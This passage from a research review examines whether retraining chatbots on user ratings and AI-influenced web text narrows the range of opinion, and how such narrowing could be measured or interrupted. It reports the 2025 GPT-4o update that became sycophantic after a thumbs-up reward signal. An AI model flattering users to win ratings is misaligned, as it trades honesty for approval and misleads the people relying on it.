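| Google | Used for adults unless they turn off Keep Activity | Separate terms may apply | May release the last 24 hours of chats, even with Keep Activity off |
| Anthropic | Used unless the user opts out | Not used by default | May release the whole conversation |

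The last column matters most for preference data. People who have refused to share their chats can still contribute to training, but only if they rate responses, for example by clicking a thumbs-up button. Most people who use a chatbot only through their employer contribute nothing. If the people who contribute nothing hold different opinions from those who do contribute, the data will be skewed before any feedback loop begins.

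Companies also pay people to judge answers. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers read some Gemini chats, assess the answers and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. A reviewer who drafted those suggestions with a chatbot would add the chatbot's influence to the training data, much as annotators did in the labeling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. People do sometimes use AI when asked for their own judgment. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites an estimate that language models may have substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for several major AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. But peer reviewers are specialists who write at length, so this figure is a poor guide to how often paid raters use AI.

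### When OpenAI gave users' ratings more influence

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably amplified the shift.

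OpenAI's checks before the launch relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. It gave the update to a small number of users and got good results from their ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the model. The high ratings were weak evidence of quality, because OpenAI had partly trained the model to get them. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and trusted the user data.

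OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT‑4o update on April 28, four days after starting to release it. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

This is good evidence that ratings can change a deployed model within a single retraining round. It does not show how large the ratings' effect was, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. It also does not show that opinions narrowed. A model that agrees with everyone gives different answers to people who disagree with each other. That makes it more like the personalized assistants Timoneda tested than like a model that always defends the majority's view. OpenAI withdrew the update so quickly that a successor is unlikely to have learned much from people's reactions to it.

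According to the same account, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, each involving new training after pretraining. At that pace, the 22 rounds in the earlier video example would take about four and a half years instead of eleven.

### How much web text involves AI

Text from the web is the other main path back into training. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. They ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million pages sampled from 71 snapshots of the web, going back to January 2019. They used pages from before 2022, when hardly any AI text existed, to help estimate how often the detectors wrongly flag human writing, and collections of text with known authorship to help estimate how much AI text the detectors miss.

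Other estimates differ mainly because they count different things.

| Estimate | Pages counted | Share with signs of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All crawlable pages, in any language, August 2026 | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English-language websites, mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Pew Research Center | English-language pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
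| Pew Research Center | English-language .com pages of any age, 2026 | About 10% |

New pages contain more AI text than the web as a whole, which still includes many pages from before ChatGPT. That explains why Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, reached a higher figure than Visokay and colleagues did for a date more than a year earlier. The Pew Research Center's 35% covers only the 10% to 15% of sampled pages that have a publication date in their code. Pew's 10% for .com pages is much lower than Visokay and colleagues' estimate, probably in part because Pew did not correct for AI text its detector missed.

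The share of all web pages that contain AI text has been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. It can keep growing even if the share among new pages stops rising. If half of all new pages contained AI text, for example, the overall share would keep moving toward half as new pages accumulated.

AI text is most common in the least connected parts of the web. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many important sites link to them. In the top group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. In the bottom group, mostly small businesses, local organizations and personal sites, 27.5% of pages did. The two lowest groups accounted for about four fifths of the total increase since late 2021. This could matter for rare local opinions, such as a minority view on one town's parking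 rules, because they are more likely to appear on these sites than on Wikipedia.

But the 24% includes pages whose writers only asked a chatbot to fix the grammar, and it leaves out pages that people wrote themselves using arguments from a chatbot.

A rough calculation suggests how strong the text path might be. Suppose that the 24% of pages with AI text all took their positions from the current model, and that 6% of the other pages did too. The 6% comes from the earlier example in which a fifth of the people writing about city traffic had asked a chatbot about it. The model would then supply 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.06, or about 29%, of the positions. Under the imitation equation, each round of retraining on such text would remove 71% of the gap between the model and unexposed opinion. At these levels, retraining on web text would still move models back toward the variety of human opinion, provided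 that developers train on a representative sample and exposure does not permanently change what people think.

### A faster loop through search

Chatbots can also take in model-written text without retraining, because many search the web before answering. The marketing firm Graphite collected the pages ChatGPT cited in response to about a thousand test questions. According to Graphite's *AI Search Collapse*, a detector classified 38.9% of the cited pages as wholly or partly AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Most of the questions asked for comparisons of products, businesses or people. For a smaller set of more general questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, the share rose from 20.6% to 27.5%.

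Graphite then simulated what might happen if people published a model's answers and the model later found them. In one version, a model answered a question ten times using real web pages as sources. The researchers turned one answer into an article, replaced one of the original pages with it and asked again. When they asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, the first ten answers named different sets of streamers. After five rounds, every streamer appeared either in all ten answers or in none. One who had appeared in half of the answers now appeared in all of them, while a more popular one no longer appeared. Repeating the simulation left a different set of streamers.

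Across three versions of the test, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended with the model giving essentially the same answer every time. This did not happen in simulations without self-written articles. These articles had a disproportionate influence because the models cited them more often than other pages, even after Graphite accounted for differences in quality.

These simulations exaggerate the danger in one respect, because no new human articles appeared while the model's articles accumulated. They also measured only model output. A chatbot can search the web thousands of times between two training rounds, so its answers may become less varied for reasons other than retraining.

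### What people asked ChatGPT as its versions changed

The most direct test of the whole loop uses WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over a year on a website that gave people access to OpenAI's models. Qiu and colleagues, whose lock-in theorem and simulation came up earlier, checked whether the variety of what these users wrote about fell. They first removed about 98,000 conversations that opened with the same text as many others, since most probably came from automated applications.

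A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, and the researchers arranged 5.4 million of them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad clusters near the root. Their main analysis covered only the most value-laden 2.5%, which concerned morality, politics or religion. They measured variety by drawing two concepts at random and finding the smallest cluster that contains both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and c is the number in that cluster, their measure, lineage diversity, is

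D = 1 − log(average of T/c) / log T

If the concepts are so unrelated that only the whole tree contains both, T/c is always 1 and D is 1. If everyone mentions the same concept, c is 1 and D is 0.

This measure is very sensitive to repetition. In a tree of a million concepts, D is 0.5 if every pair belongs to a cluster of 1,000, but it is also 0.5 if 999 pairs in every 1,000 are completely unrelated and the remaining pair is one concept drawn twice. A fall in D could therefore mean that people's interests have contracted generally or that a few subjects have become more popular. Losing a rare concept would hardly change D.

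D also measures subjects, and people can take opposite positions on the same subject. If one person asks for arguments in favor of a charge on cars and another asks for arguments against it, both may add the same concept to the data. People's opinions about the charge could therefore converge without affecting D.

Qiu and colleagues used a regression kink design to test whether the trend in variety bent downward when a new version replaced an old one. If growth in variety slowed from two points a month to half a point, that would count as a downward kink, even though variety was still increasing. The paper's abstract describes the results as drops in diversity, which is easy to misread as falls in level. The method assumes that other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend on the day of a switch is probably due to the switch.

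The researchers had enough data to test three switches, one between versions of GPT-4 and two between versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper model. They repeated the analysis with five other measures, some of which covered all subjects instead of only value-laden ones.

| Test | Main measure | Other five measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trend over the year, GPT-4 | Down | Broadly the same |
| Trend over the year, GPT-3.5 | Up | Mixed |
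| Kink at the GPT-4 switch | Downward | Broadly the same |
| Kink at the first GPT-3.5 switch | Downward | Broadly the same |
| Kink at the second GPT-3.5 switch | Downward | One clearly downward, three unclear, one possibly upward |
| Effect of each switch on individual heavy users | Down, but not statistically significant (p = 0.07) | All down, two of them significantly |

A simple account of narrowing does not easily explain the different trends for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, because both models went through version changes. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may also have learned to use the models for more purposes, which would increase variety.

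The last row comes from an analysis of the most active 1% of users. It estimates how the variety of a person's concepts changed with each switch, after accounting for the date, the person's language, the length of their messages and other factors. The main measure covered 181 people. All six effects were negative, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the measures draw on overlapping data. If the measures were independent and the switches had no effect, there would be about a 1 in 64 chance of all six being negative. Overlapping measures agree by chance much more often. The two significant results had p-values of 0.030 and 0.035, which would not pass a strict correction for testing six measures.

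### Other explanations for the kinks

People choose which model to use and can switch when a new version arrives. If people with specialized tasks moved from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, variety would fall among GPT-4's users and rise among GPT-3.5's, even if no one's interests had narrowed. Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the large difference for value-laden concepts. Following the same people over time reduces the problem, but they could still change which tasks they use each model for.

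A new version also has different abilities. It might refuse more political requests or handle some popular task better, and either change could alter what people ask. That shift in requests would produce a kink even if OpenAI had trained the new version without any user data. The kinks are therefore evidence about the effect of replacing a model, and the loop is only one possible cause of that effect.

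There is also no proof that the new versions had learned from these users. WildChat's website reached the models through OpenAI's API, the interface for other companies' software, and OpenAI does not train on API content by default, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Qiu and colleagues reply that this does not matter if WildChat's users resembled ChatGPT's users in general, because OpenAI could have learned the same things from the others. That is reasonable, but they assumed that the new versions learned from users' data and did not measure how much.

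With only three switches, coincidence is also hard to rule out. A school holiday or an election near one of the dates could change the trend, and the GPT-4 data have a four-month gap. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they are not certain what caused the changes.

### Changes in public writing and speech

Evidence from outside chatbots avoids some of these problems because it covers what people publish and say to each other. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, Dolezal and colleagues tested six common beliefs about how AI text affects the web, using 33 monthly samples of English-language websites from August 2022 to May 2025. The results supported two of them. As AI text became more common, pages became more similar in meaning and more positive in tone. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence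 that style became less varied or that factual accuracy fell.

Similar AI-written pages could account for this whole change without people expressing fewer ideas. With the first set of values used earlier to illustrate the formula from Nguyen and colleagues, average dissimilarity falls from 0.6 to 0.53 if AI pages grow from nothing to 35% of the total, even if every human writer is as original as before. Readers would still encounter less variety, but because of model output rather than a change in human opinion.

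Most of the evidence on professional writing measures how common AI assistance is. The studies that Liapis and Panagopoulos cite estimate that authors used language models on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. By late that year, models had assisted with about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24% in corporate ones. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles published in American newspapers in summer 2025, which detected AI use in about 9%, mostly in small local outlets. These figures show that many writers are exposed to model output, but they don't measure how many positions those writers express.

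Unscripted speech is more revealing because the speaker is unlikely to be reading out a chatbot's words. A study cited by Liapis and Panagopoulos found that words typical of language models have become more common in unscripted speech since ChatGPT's release. In an experiment, even brief exposure to a chatbot's word choices led people to adopt them. Together, these results suggest that people carry some of what they read from a chatbot into conversations with others. The trend alone would be weaker evidence, since some of those words might have become more common anyway.

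However, words can spread without the opinions that came with them. Residents could also stop proposing a car-free centre without any noticeable change in vocabulary. Measures of meaning, such as the one Dolezal and colleagues used, come closer to measuring opinions, but like lineage diversity, they can miss disagreement between people who discuss the same subject. To detect narrowing of opinion, researchers would have to classify the position each text takes on a particular question and count how many people hold each position.

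### Which links have been observed

Nobody appears to have observed the whole loop narrowing the range of opinions people express. Researchers and companies have documented several of its steps separately, some of them only in experiments.

| Link | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Users' chats and ratings enter training | Developers' own policies | How much of the data they use |
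| Ratings change a model's behavior | The GPT-4o update | Whether ratings make its political or moral positions less varied |
| Model text reaches the public | About a quarter of web pages contain some | How many of those pages express the model's positions |
| People adopt a model's words | Unscripted speech | Whether they also adopt its opinions |
| People adopt a model's positions | Experiments with slanted assistants | How large the effect is in ordinary use, and how long it lasts |
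| New versions change the variety of what users write about | WildChat, with mixed results | Whether learning from users is the cause |
| The next model learns the positions that its predecessor spread | Simulations and small training experiments | Whether it happens in a deployed chatbot |

The last link makes the process a loop. To observe it, researchers would need to know that a model had moved people toward a position, that those people's texts or ratings had entered the next model's training, and that the next model favored the position more as a result. Outsiders can study the first step, but only the developers have the records needed for the other two.

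Wright and colleagues found that models' answers became more varied over a period when developers repeatedly released new versions, which is some evidence against a strong loop. Variety could still have risen if the loop was weak and improvements in the models outweighed its effect, or if the loop narrowed only the answers to contested questions.

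## How could narrowing be detected?

Other things changed when a new model arrived in the WildChat study, so the study could not isolate the effect of what the model had learned from its users. A convincing test must compare people who differ only in their place in the feedback loop, follow them through several retraining rounds, and count the positions they take on particular questions. It must also check whether people who stop expressing a view still hold it. No published experiment appears to have done all of this, but researchers have already developed many of the components such a test needs.

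### A three-arm experiment

Researchers could randomly divide volunteers into three groups and ask for their opinions on local questions every week. The first group uses no chatbot. The second uses a fixed, older model. The third starts with the same model, but the researchers retrain it every week on its users' ratings and text. Comparing the range of opinions in the first two groups measures the effect of using a chatbot, while comparing the second and third isolates the effect of repeated retraining on user feedback.

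Further training can change a model whatever data it uses, so the comparison between the two models could include an extra arm, with a model retrained just as often on text from the no-model arm. If opinions narrowed only where the model learned from its own users, the influenced feedback would be the likely cause. People may also rate answers differently if they believe a model is learning from them. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), researchers told some participants that a system would update from their feedback while secretly keeping its accuracy constant. Telling everyone with a chatbot the same thing about whether it learns from them would remove this difference between the arms.

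Existing experiments come fairly close to testing for narrowing. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) compares the variety of ideas among writers with no AI, one assistant or two, but no assistant learns from the writers. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants were instructed to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, which would be long enough for four weekly retraining rounds.

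The loop's effect may be much harder to detect than that of exposure. In the earlier 60/30/10 example with reinforcement, if β is 0.2, the rarest position ends at 7.5% with a fixed model and 7.0% with a retrained one. To have an 80% chance of detecting each effect at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,000 people per arm for exposure and 37,000 for the loop. If β is 0.5, the rarest position ends at 4.8% with the fixed model and 2.2% with the retrained one, and researchers would need only about 770 people per arm to detect the loop's effect.

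### Randomizing groups

Those figures assume that participants do not influence each other. But someone in the no-model arm may hear a chatbot's arguments from a neighbour in another arm, which makes the arms look more alike than they should. Researchers can reduce this problem by randomizing whole towns, schools or online forums.

*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) did this on a small scale, with 1,786 participants in one experiment and 2,611 in another. The researchers randomly assigned groups of four or five to ten-minute discussions with or without a bot that raised missing arguments. The bot widened the range of arguments. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), the average similarity between people's own posts fell from 0.40 to about 0.30 when AI agents joined the discussion. A fair test therefore has to allow that exposure may widen the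 range of opinions.

Each group in the retrained-model arm also needs its own model. If they all share one, the researchers observe a single loop, however many people take part, and chance could explain where it ends up, as in Graphite's simulations. With 20 towns, each with its own separately retrained model, researchers could see whether loops narrow opinion consistently. They would need to measure variety within each town, because towns that settled on different positions could still look varied when combined.

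Keeping the loops separate has drawbacks, but Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* that when two algorithms learn from shared data, a test should measure the feedback within each algorithm and suppress the feedback between them. In a test that randomized countries, one algorithm promoted recent content. Engagement with that content was also higher in control countries whose users had previously shared more content with the treated countries, which suggests that the treatment had leaked through the shared data.

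Training each model only on its own users' data prevents this leak, but Brennan and colleagues warn that less data can make the algorithms worse, sometimes by different amounts. A model that learns from a small town will also miss rare views by chance more often than one that learns from millions of people, so the experiment could exaggerate the loss of those views. Switching everyone back and forth between arms would avoid splitting the data, but any lasting influence from one arm would carry over into the next period.

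### When a lab will not cooperate

Qiu and colleagues think that AI companies are best placed to run randomized tests, because they control the models and have long records of use. Without the companies' help, researchers could use staggered releases. If a new version reaches some countries months before others, researchers can compare changes in opinion between them. News that affects all the countries equally would cancel out. This works only if the order of release is unrelated to how opinion was already changing, and it measures the effect of the new version as a whole.

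Qiu and colleagues also suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers on participants' own computers. Researchers have used similar tools to study social media and search. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains how an extension can capture a feed, edit it and show the user the result without the platform's help. In *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt randomly rearranged search results for more than 80 people over five months and about 57,000 searches. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes an extension that inserts content into Reddit pages and keeps participants' votes and comments on the experimental content within the study.

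These extensions change what people see but do not retrain a model. To study the effect of retraining, researchers could replace a chatbot's answers with those of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train, and then retrain it on participants' reactions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues chose a new arrangement at random for every search, but an experiment on opinions would have to keep each group in the same condition throughout, because the effect builds up over time. People willing to install such an extension may also differ from the general public.

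### Asking every version the same questions

A cheaper approach is to put a fixed set of opinion questions to every version of a model and compare its answers with survey results. The World Values Survey is a good source. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), its latest wave covers 66 countries and regions with more than 1,000 respondents in each, and most of its questions stay consistent between waves. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) calculates the share of a group that gives answer r as

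P(r) = (sum of wᵢ over the people who chose r) / (sum of wᵢ over everyone in the group)

where wᵢ is a survey weight that corrects for people the sample over- or under-represents. The model's share is the number of times it gives answer r divided by its total number of answers. A monitor should report the gap for every answer, including the least popular. The gap can be large. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), between 97% and 100% of the American personas that GPT-6-sol played chose the same side on three of five questions from Pew surveys.

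Detecting a decline in a rare answer requires asking the same question many times. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 3% of responses, researchers would need about 1,500 responses to the question from each version of the model.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how to test what such a set of questions can detect. A null test first compares two samples from the same model to see how much they differ by chance. Kaplan then trained models on data containing known shares of harmful advice and checked whether the questions detected the resulting changes. The method also gives the smallest change it can reliably detect. A test for narrowing could instead train copies of a model on data with half of the support for a minority view removed.

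Researchers should test for narrowing with the model's reasoning both on and off, because the results can differ. One of Kaplan's models changed steadily with the share of harmful data when its reasoning was off, but showed almost no change when it reasoned before answering, even after training on data that was three-quarters harmful.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) is an example of a fixed test with human answers for comparison. Parikh put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, usually eight times each. In 14 categories with full human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models, counting each model's most frequent answer as one vote, and 8.9 for people. When naming fruits, 14% of people said orange first, but only three of 828 model answers were orange.

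Later releases from the major companies appeared more conformist, with a correlation of −0.27 between release order and how unusual a model's answers were. When Parikh separated small models from flagships, the correlation weakened to −0.12 and was no longer statistically significant. Monitoring that mixes different kinds of model can therefore show a trend that comes partly from which models companies released.

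Results also depend on how and when a model is questioned. *GYROval* (2026) reports that forcing a model to choose an option changes its answers, though studies disagree about the direction. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) finds that the distribution of opinions a model states can differ from the probabilities it assigns to the answers. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes daily tests in which Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five days in the week before its successor's release. Testing it only on one of those days would have given a misleading baseline.

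### Estimating the strength of feedback

Successive versions can also reveal how strongly a model influences its own training data. In Hardt's basic model, each change in the predictions is β times the previous change, so two updates are enough to find β. Suppose a model's prediction moves from 0.30 to 0.50 and then to 0.62. The changes are 0.20 and 0.12, which gives

β = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6

If the developer uses the penalty δ described earlier, the ratio must be multiplied by 1 + δ. Hardt also calculates the part of the response that does not depend on the model, which here is 0.50 − 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.32. Retraining would then settle at 0.32 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.80, so the endpoint can be predicted before the loop converges.

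The estimate fails if public opinion changes for other reasons. With a constant β,

second change = β × first change + shift in the stable signal

If a news story shifts the stable signal by 0.06, a β of only 0.3 produces the same second change, since 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.12. A β of 0.8 also produces that change if the signal shifts by −0.04. Researchers could correct the estimate if they had an independent measure of the shift, for example from people who had little contact with the model. Even a small error in the middle prediction, of up to 0.03 in either direction, can put the estimate anywhere from 0.39 to 0.88.

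Even an accurate ratio doesn't show whether opinions will narrow. Under imitation, a ratio of 0.6 means that λ is 0.6, and the population returns to its unexposed split of 60/30/10. Under reinforcement with full reversion, a population with the same ratio settles at 84/15/1. If β is 0.1 and people return only halfway to their own views between rounds, the ratio is again 0.6, but the population settles at 65/28/7. Researchers need data on people as well as models to tell these cases apart.

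### Forecasting the loss of rare content

A method published in November 2026 estimates the risk of losing rare content without running the whole retraining loop. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained small generators on 128 examples per round. Some examples were real and the rest came from the previous generator, with noise added in many runs. A run counted as a failure if, after six rounds, the generator produced the most typical of the rare examples less than half as often as they occurred in the real data.

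To forecast failure, the researchers train many generators for one round on datasets with different numbers of rare examples and record how often each generator produces rare examples. From this they calculate the probability of each possible number of rare examples in the next training set. They repeat the calculation for six rounds to get the risk of failure.

The researchers fixed their forecasts before running the full loops that tested them. For nine of ten simple generators, which produced points on a plane, the forecast risk differed from the observed risk by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, the error was 16.4 points because unusual outputs built up over successive rounds, which a single round did not reveal. In tests with pictures of common T-shirts and rarer bags, the average error was about 3 points. In one of these tests, the forecast risk was 34.6% and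 the observed risk was 35.4%.

The bags also show how a broad category can hide a loss within it. After six rounds with noise, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the share of typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level. Similarly, a chatbot might argue for restricting cars as often as before, but make vague remarks about traffic instead of specifically proposing to remove cars from the centre.

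Zhang and colleagues did not test language models or opinions. Applying the method to opinions would require a similar calibration for people. Researchers could randomly assign people to chatbots that mention a car-free centre in 0%, 2%, 5% or 10% of their answers, and record how many then propose it themselves. The experiment would also help show whether people respond by imitation or reinforcement. But if exposure has lasting effects, people may respond differently in the sixth round than in the first, and the forecast could fail as it did for the tenth generator.

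Another obstacle is that the image forecasts required thousands of training runs, which is practical only for small models, and the results may not transfer to large ones. Even among these small generators, a forecast calibrated without noise predicted a risk of 8.8% in a noisy setting where the observed risk was 35.4%.

### Panels and anonymous answers

Outside an experiment, researchers could measure changes in people's opinions with panel surveys that include some people who rarely use chatbots. They should compare how much each group's opinions change, since the groups may have held different views from the start. If a minority view declines only among heavy users, the chatbot is a plausible cause, although heavy users may differ in other ways that affect their opinions. Data from people who rarely use chatbots would also provide the estimate of outside shifts that Hardt's method requires.

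Even people who avoid chatbots encounter their arguments on websites and in conversation. As chatbots spread, the people who still avoid them may also become less typical of the public. Researchers should therefore recruit panels early and record participants' opinions before they start using a chatbot.

Asking people about their exposure to AI is not enough. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, 61% of participants in discussions without any AI thought that someone was an AI, nearly as many as in discussions that included one. Detecting AI in participants' writing is also difficult because frequent model changes undermine screening, according to *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026). Usage logs that participants agree to share would be better evidence, although they leave out indirect exposure.

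Researchers can distinguish silence from a change of belief by asking each person for their opinion both publicly and anonymously. Suppose 10% of residents initially support a car-free centre in both settings.

| Public support later | Anonymous support later | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | Supporters have fallen silent |
| 3% | 3% | Supporters have changed their minds or no longer think of the option |
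| 10% | 3% | Some people express a view they no longer hold |

Follow-up questions about which arguments people have encountered would help explain the middle case. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. Repeating this question in each survey would show whether people stop speaking after they begin to feel outnumbered.

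Some people may not trust a promise of anonymity, and a list experiment lets them reveal less. Half the participants see a few statements, the other half see the same list plus a sensitive one, and everyone reports only how many they agree with. The difference between the two averages estimates support for the sensitive statement. *Hidden Topics* (2026) applies this method to AI models. List experiments are too imprecise to detect very rare views. With 1,000 people per list and a standard deviation of one statement, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points, so the result could not distinguish 2% support from none.

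### What common measures miss

Shannon entropy treats all categories as equally different. If a classifier counts "ban cars from the centre" and "close the centre to cars" as separate positions, entropy can rise when supporters merely change their wording. Qiu and colleagues designed lineage diversity to account for such similarities.

Embeddings also capture similarity, by representing each text as a list of numbers so that related texts lie close together, but the distance between embeddings can reflect style. In Parikh's early tests, an embedding measure made the model Ernie 4.5 look like the clearest outlier in content, but the difference came from the length and formatting of its answers. When limited to one-word answers, it was in the more conventional half of models. Style can change abruptly between versions of a model. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that GPT-5.1-Chat was much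 less verbose than GPT-5-Chat and used far less bold and italic text, so an embedding measure might register a shift in opinion when only the presentation had changed.

An average can hide the disappearance of a minority view. If ten questions each have a minority view with 5% support and one of those views vanishes, average minority support falls only to 4.5%. In a preliminary test, Kaplan found clear shifts in two of seven kinds of behavior, while the overall score did not change.

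| Measure | Possible error | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Counts different wordings as different positions | How similar the positions are |
| Embedding distance | Mistakes style for opinion | The position each text takes |
| Average across questions | Hides a view that vanished on one question | Each position's share, question by question |
| Share of a broad category | Hides the loss of a specific proposal | The share of each specific proposal |

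Researchers should also choose their main measure before they see the data. The six measures used on WildChat sometimes disagreed, so a researcher who chose among them afterwards could have supported more than one conclusion.

### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders lack both the developers' training records and a history of what the people who supplied the feedback had previously read from a chatbot. They also cannot be sure that an older model will remain available. Kaplan notes that companies update models without changing their names, so a model that researchers reach through a company's service may change during an experiment. An open-weight model solves that problem, but its users and training differ from those of a major chatbot.

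A developer could test for narrowing more directly by training two versions of its next model and randomly assigning users to them. The versions would differ only in whether their feedback came from people who had used the previous model.

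## What could interrupt the narrowing, and at what cost?

A developer who found that opinions were narrowing could change the training data, the way people rate answers, the training method or the finished chatbot's answers. Each change affects a different part of the feedback loop, so none is likely to be enough alone. Some could themselves remove opinions from the data. The evidence comes mostly from small models, simulated users or a single round of training.

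### Sorting human text from AI text

The easiest remedy is to keep text that people wrote before chatbots existed in the training data, because developers already have it. Keeping old model output as well may not help. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) held the size of the training set fixed and found that mixing in text from earlier models made no significant difference to collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues got better results from accumulating data, but they let the dataset grow.

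Newer text needs sorting, since some of it comes from models and nobody has labeled which. Drayson and colleagues trained a detector to estimate q, the probability that a machine wrote a given document. They then drew training documents at random, with weights proportional to

(1 − q)^b

where a larger b favors human-looking text more strongly. They tested this over ten generations of two very small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, with 117 and 360 million parameters. It prevented collapse in both. When half the pool was human, the models even did better than ones trained on the human half alone, so some of the synthetic text was useful.

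The detector was right about 95% of the time on familiar kinds of text and 86% of the time on unfamiliar subjects and a model it had not seen. Newer models and deliberate disguise make detection harder. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) tested five detectors on human text and on AI-styled rewrites by current models. Given a random rewrite and a random human text, only one detector rated the rewrite as more machine-like over 80% of the time. *ARB* (2026) cites a finding that translating, summarizing or paraphrasing ChatGPT's answers cut detectors' accuracy by 12 to 13 points.

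Filtering with detectors can also remove the wrong text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), a model lightly edited research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which people had certainly written. One commercial detector flagged 64% of the edited abstracts, and another flagged 38%. But the detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI rewrites that had been run through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text. A filter based on such detectors would discard the opinions of people who asked a chatbot to fix their grammar and keep disguised text that no person had thought through.

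Suppose 24% of a collection is AI text, and a filter meant to remove AI text correctly classifies 86% of both the AI and the human text. Filtering reduces the AI share to about 5%. If the AI text has all gone through a humanizer and the filter catches only 4% of it, the AI share rises to 26%, because the filter removes 14% of the human text but only 4% of the AI text. No filter of this kind would catch a person who writes out a chatbot's position in their own words.

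### Watermarks

A watermarked model slightly shifts its choice of words in a pattern, so someone with the right key can detect its text without guessing from style. European law now requires something similar. *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) sets out voluntary steps for meeting transparency duties that took effect on August 2, 2026. Systems already on the EU market had until December 2 to start marking their output, according to *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026). *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic signed the code and applies its marks outside Europe too. Some people worried that marking would make the writing worse, but experts reject that claim, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

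Watermarks should at least help a developer recognize its own model's text, which feeds back most directly. Recognizing text from other companies' models is harder because companies share no watermarking standard, as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out. Paraphrasing, translating or shortening a text can remove the mark, and attackers can forge one in human writing. Making a mark harder to remove also tends to make it easier to forge. Short factual answers and code leave too little choice of wording to carry a mark. This limit matters less for opinions, since people can word an argument for a charge on cars in many ways.

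### Buying back what users do not pick

Developers can also add reference data in every round, which keeps pulling the model back toward what people said without its influence. Fresh data cost money, and rare content usually costs the most. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* uses linear programming to find the cheapest mix that protects chosen categories. Linear programming is a standard method for minimizing a weighted sum within limits that are also weighted sums.

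Let s be the share of training data that comes from users' picks, and let m be the smallest share of the model's output that a protected category may have. In the worst case, users' picks include nothing from that category, so the reference data must supply the whole minimum. If the categories do not overlap, the category's share of the reference data, pᵢ, must satisfy

pᵢ ≥ m / (1 − s)

With N training examples per round and a cost of cᵢ for each example from category i, the reference data cost

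(1 − s) × N × Σ cᵢpᵢ

For each value of s, the program finds the cheapest shares that meet the limits. The developer then chooses the s with the lowest total cost.

Wei and colleagues tried this on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, with simulated users who initially preferred airplanes. They aimed to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% or more of the output. Each photograph from these four classes cost 25 to 30 units, compared with one unit for an airplane or automobile. Each round used 5,000 training images.

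| Reference data | Share of training data | Cost per round | Smallest protected class after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
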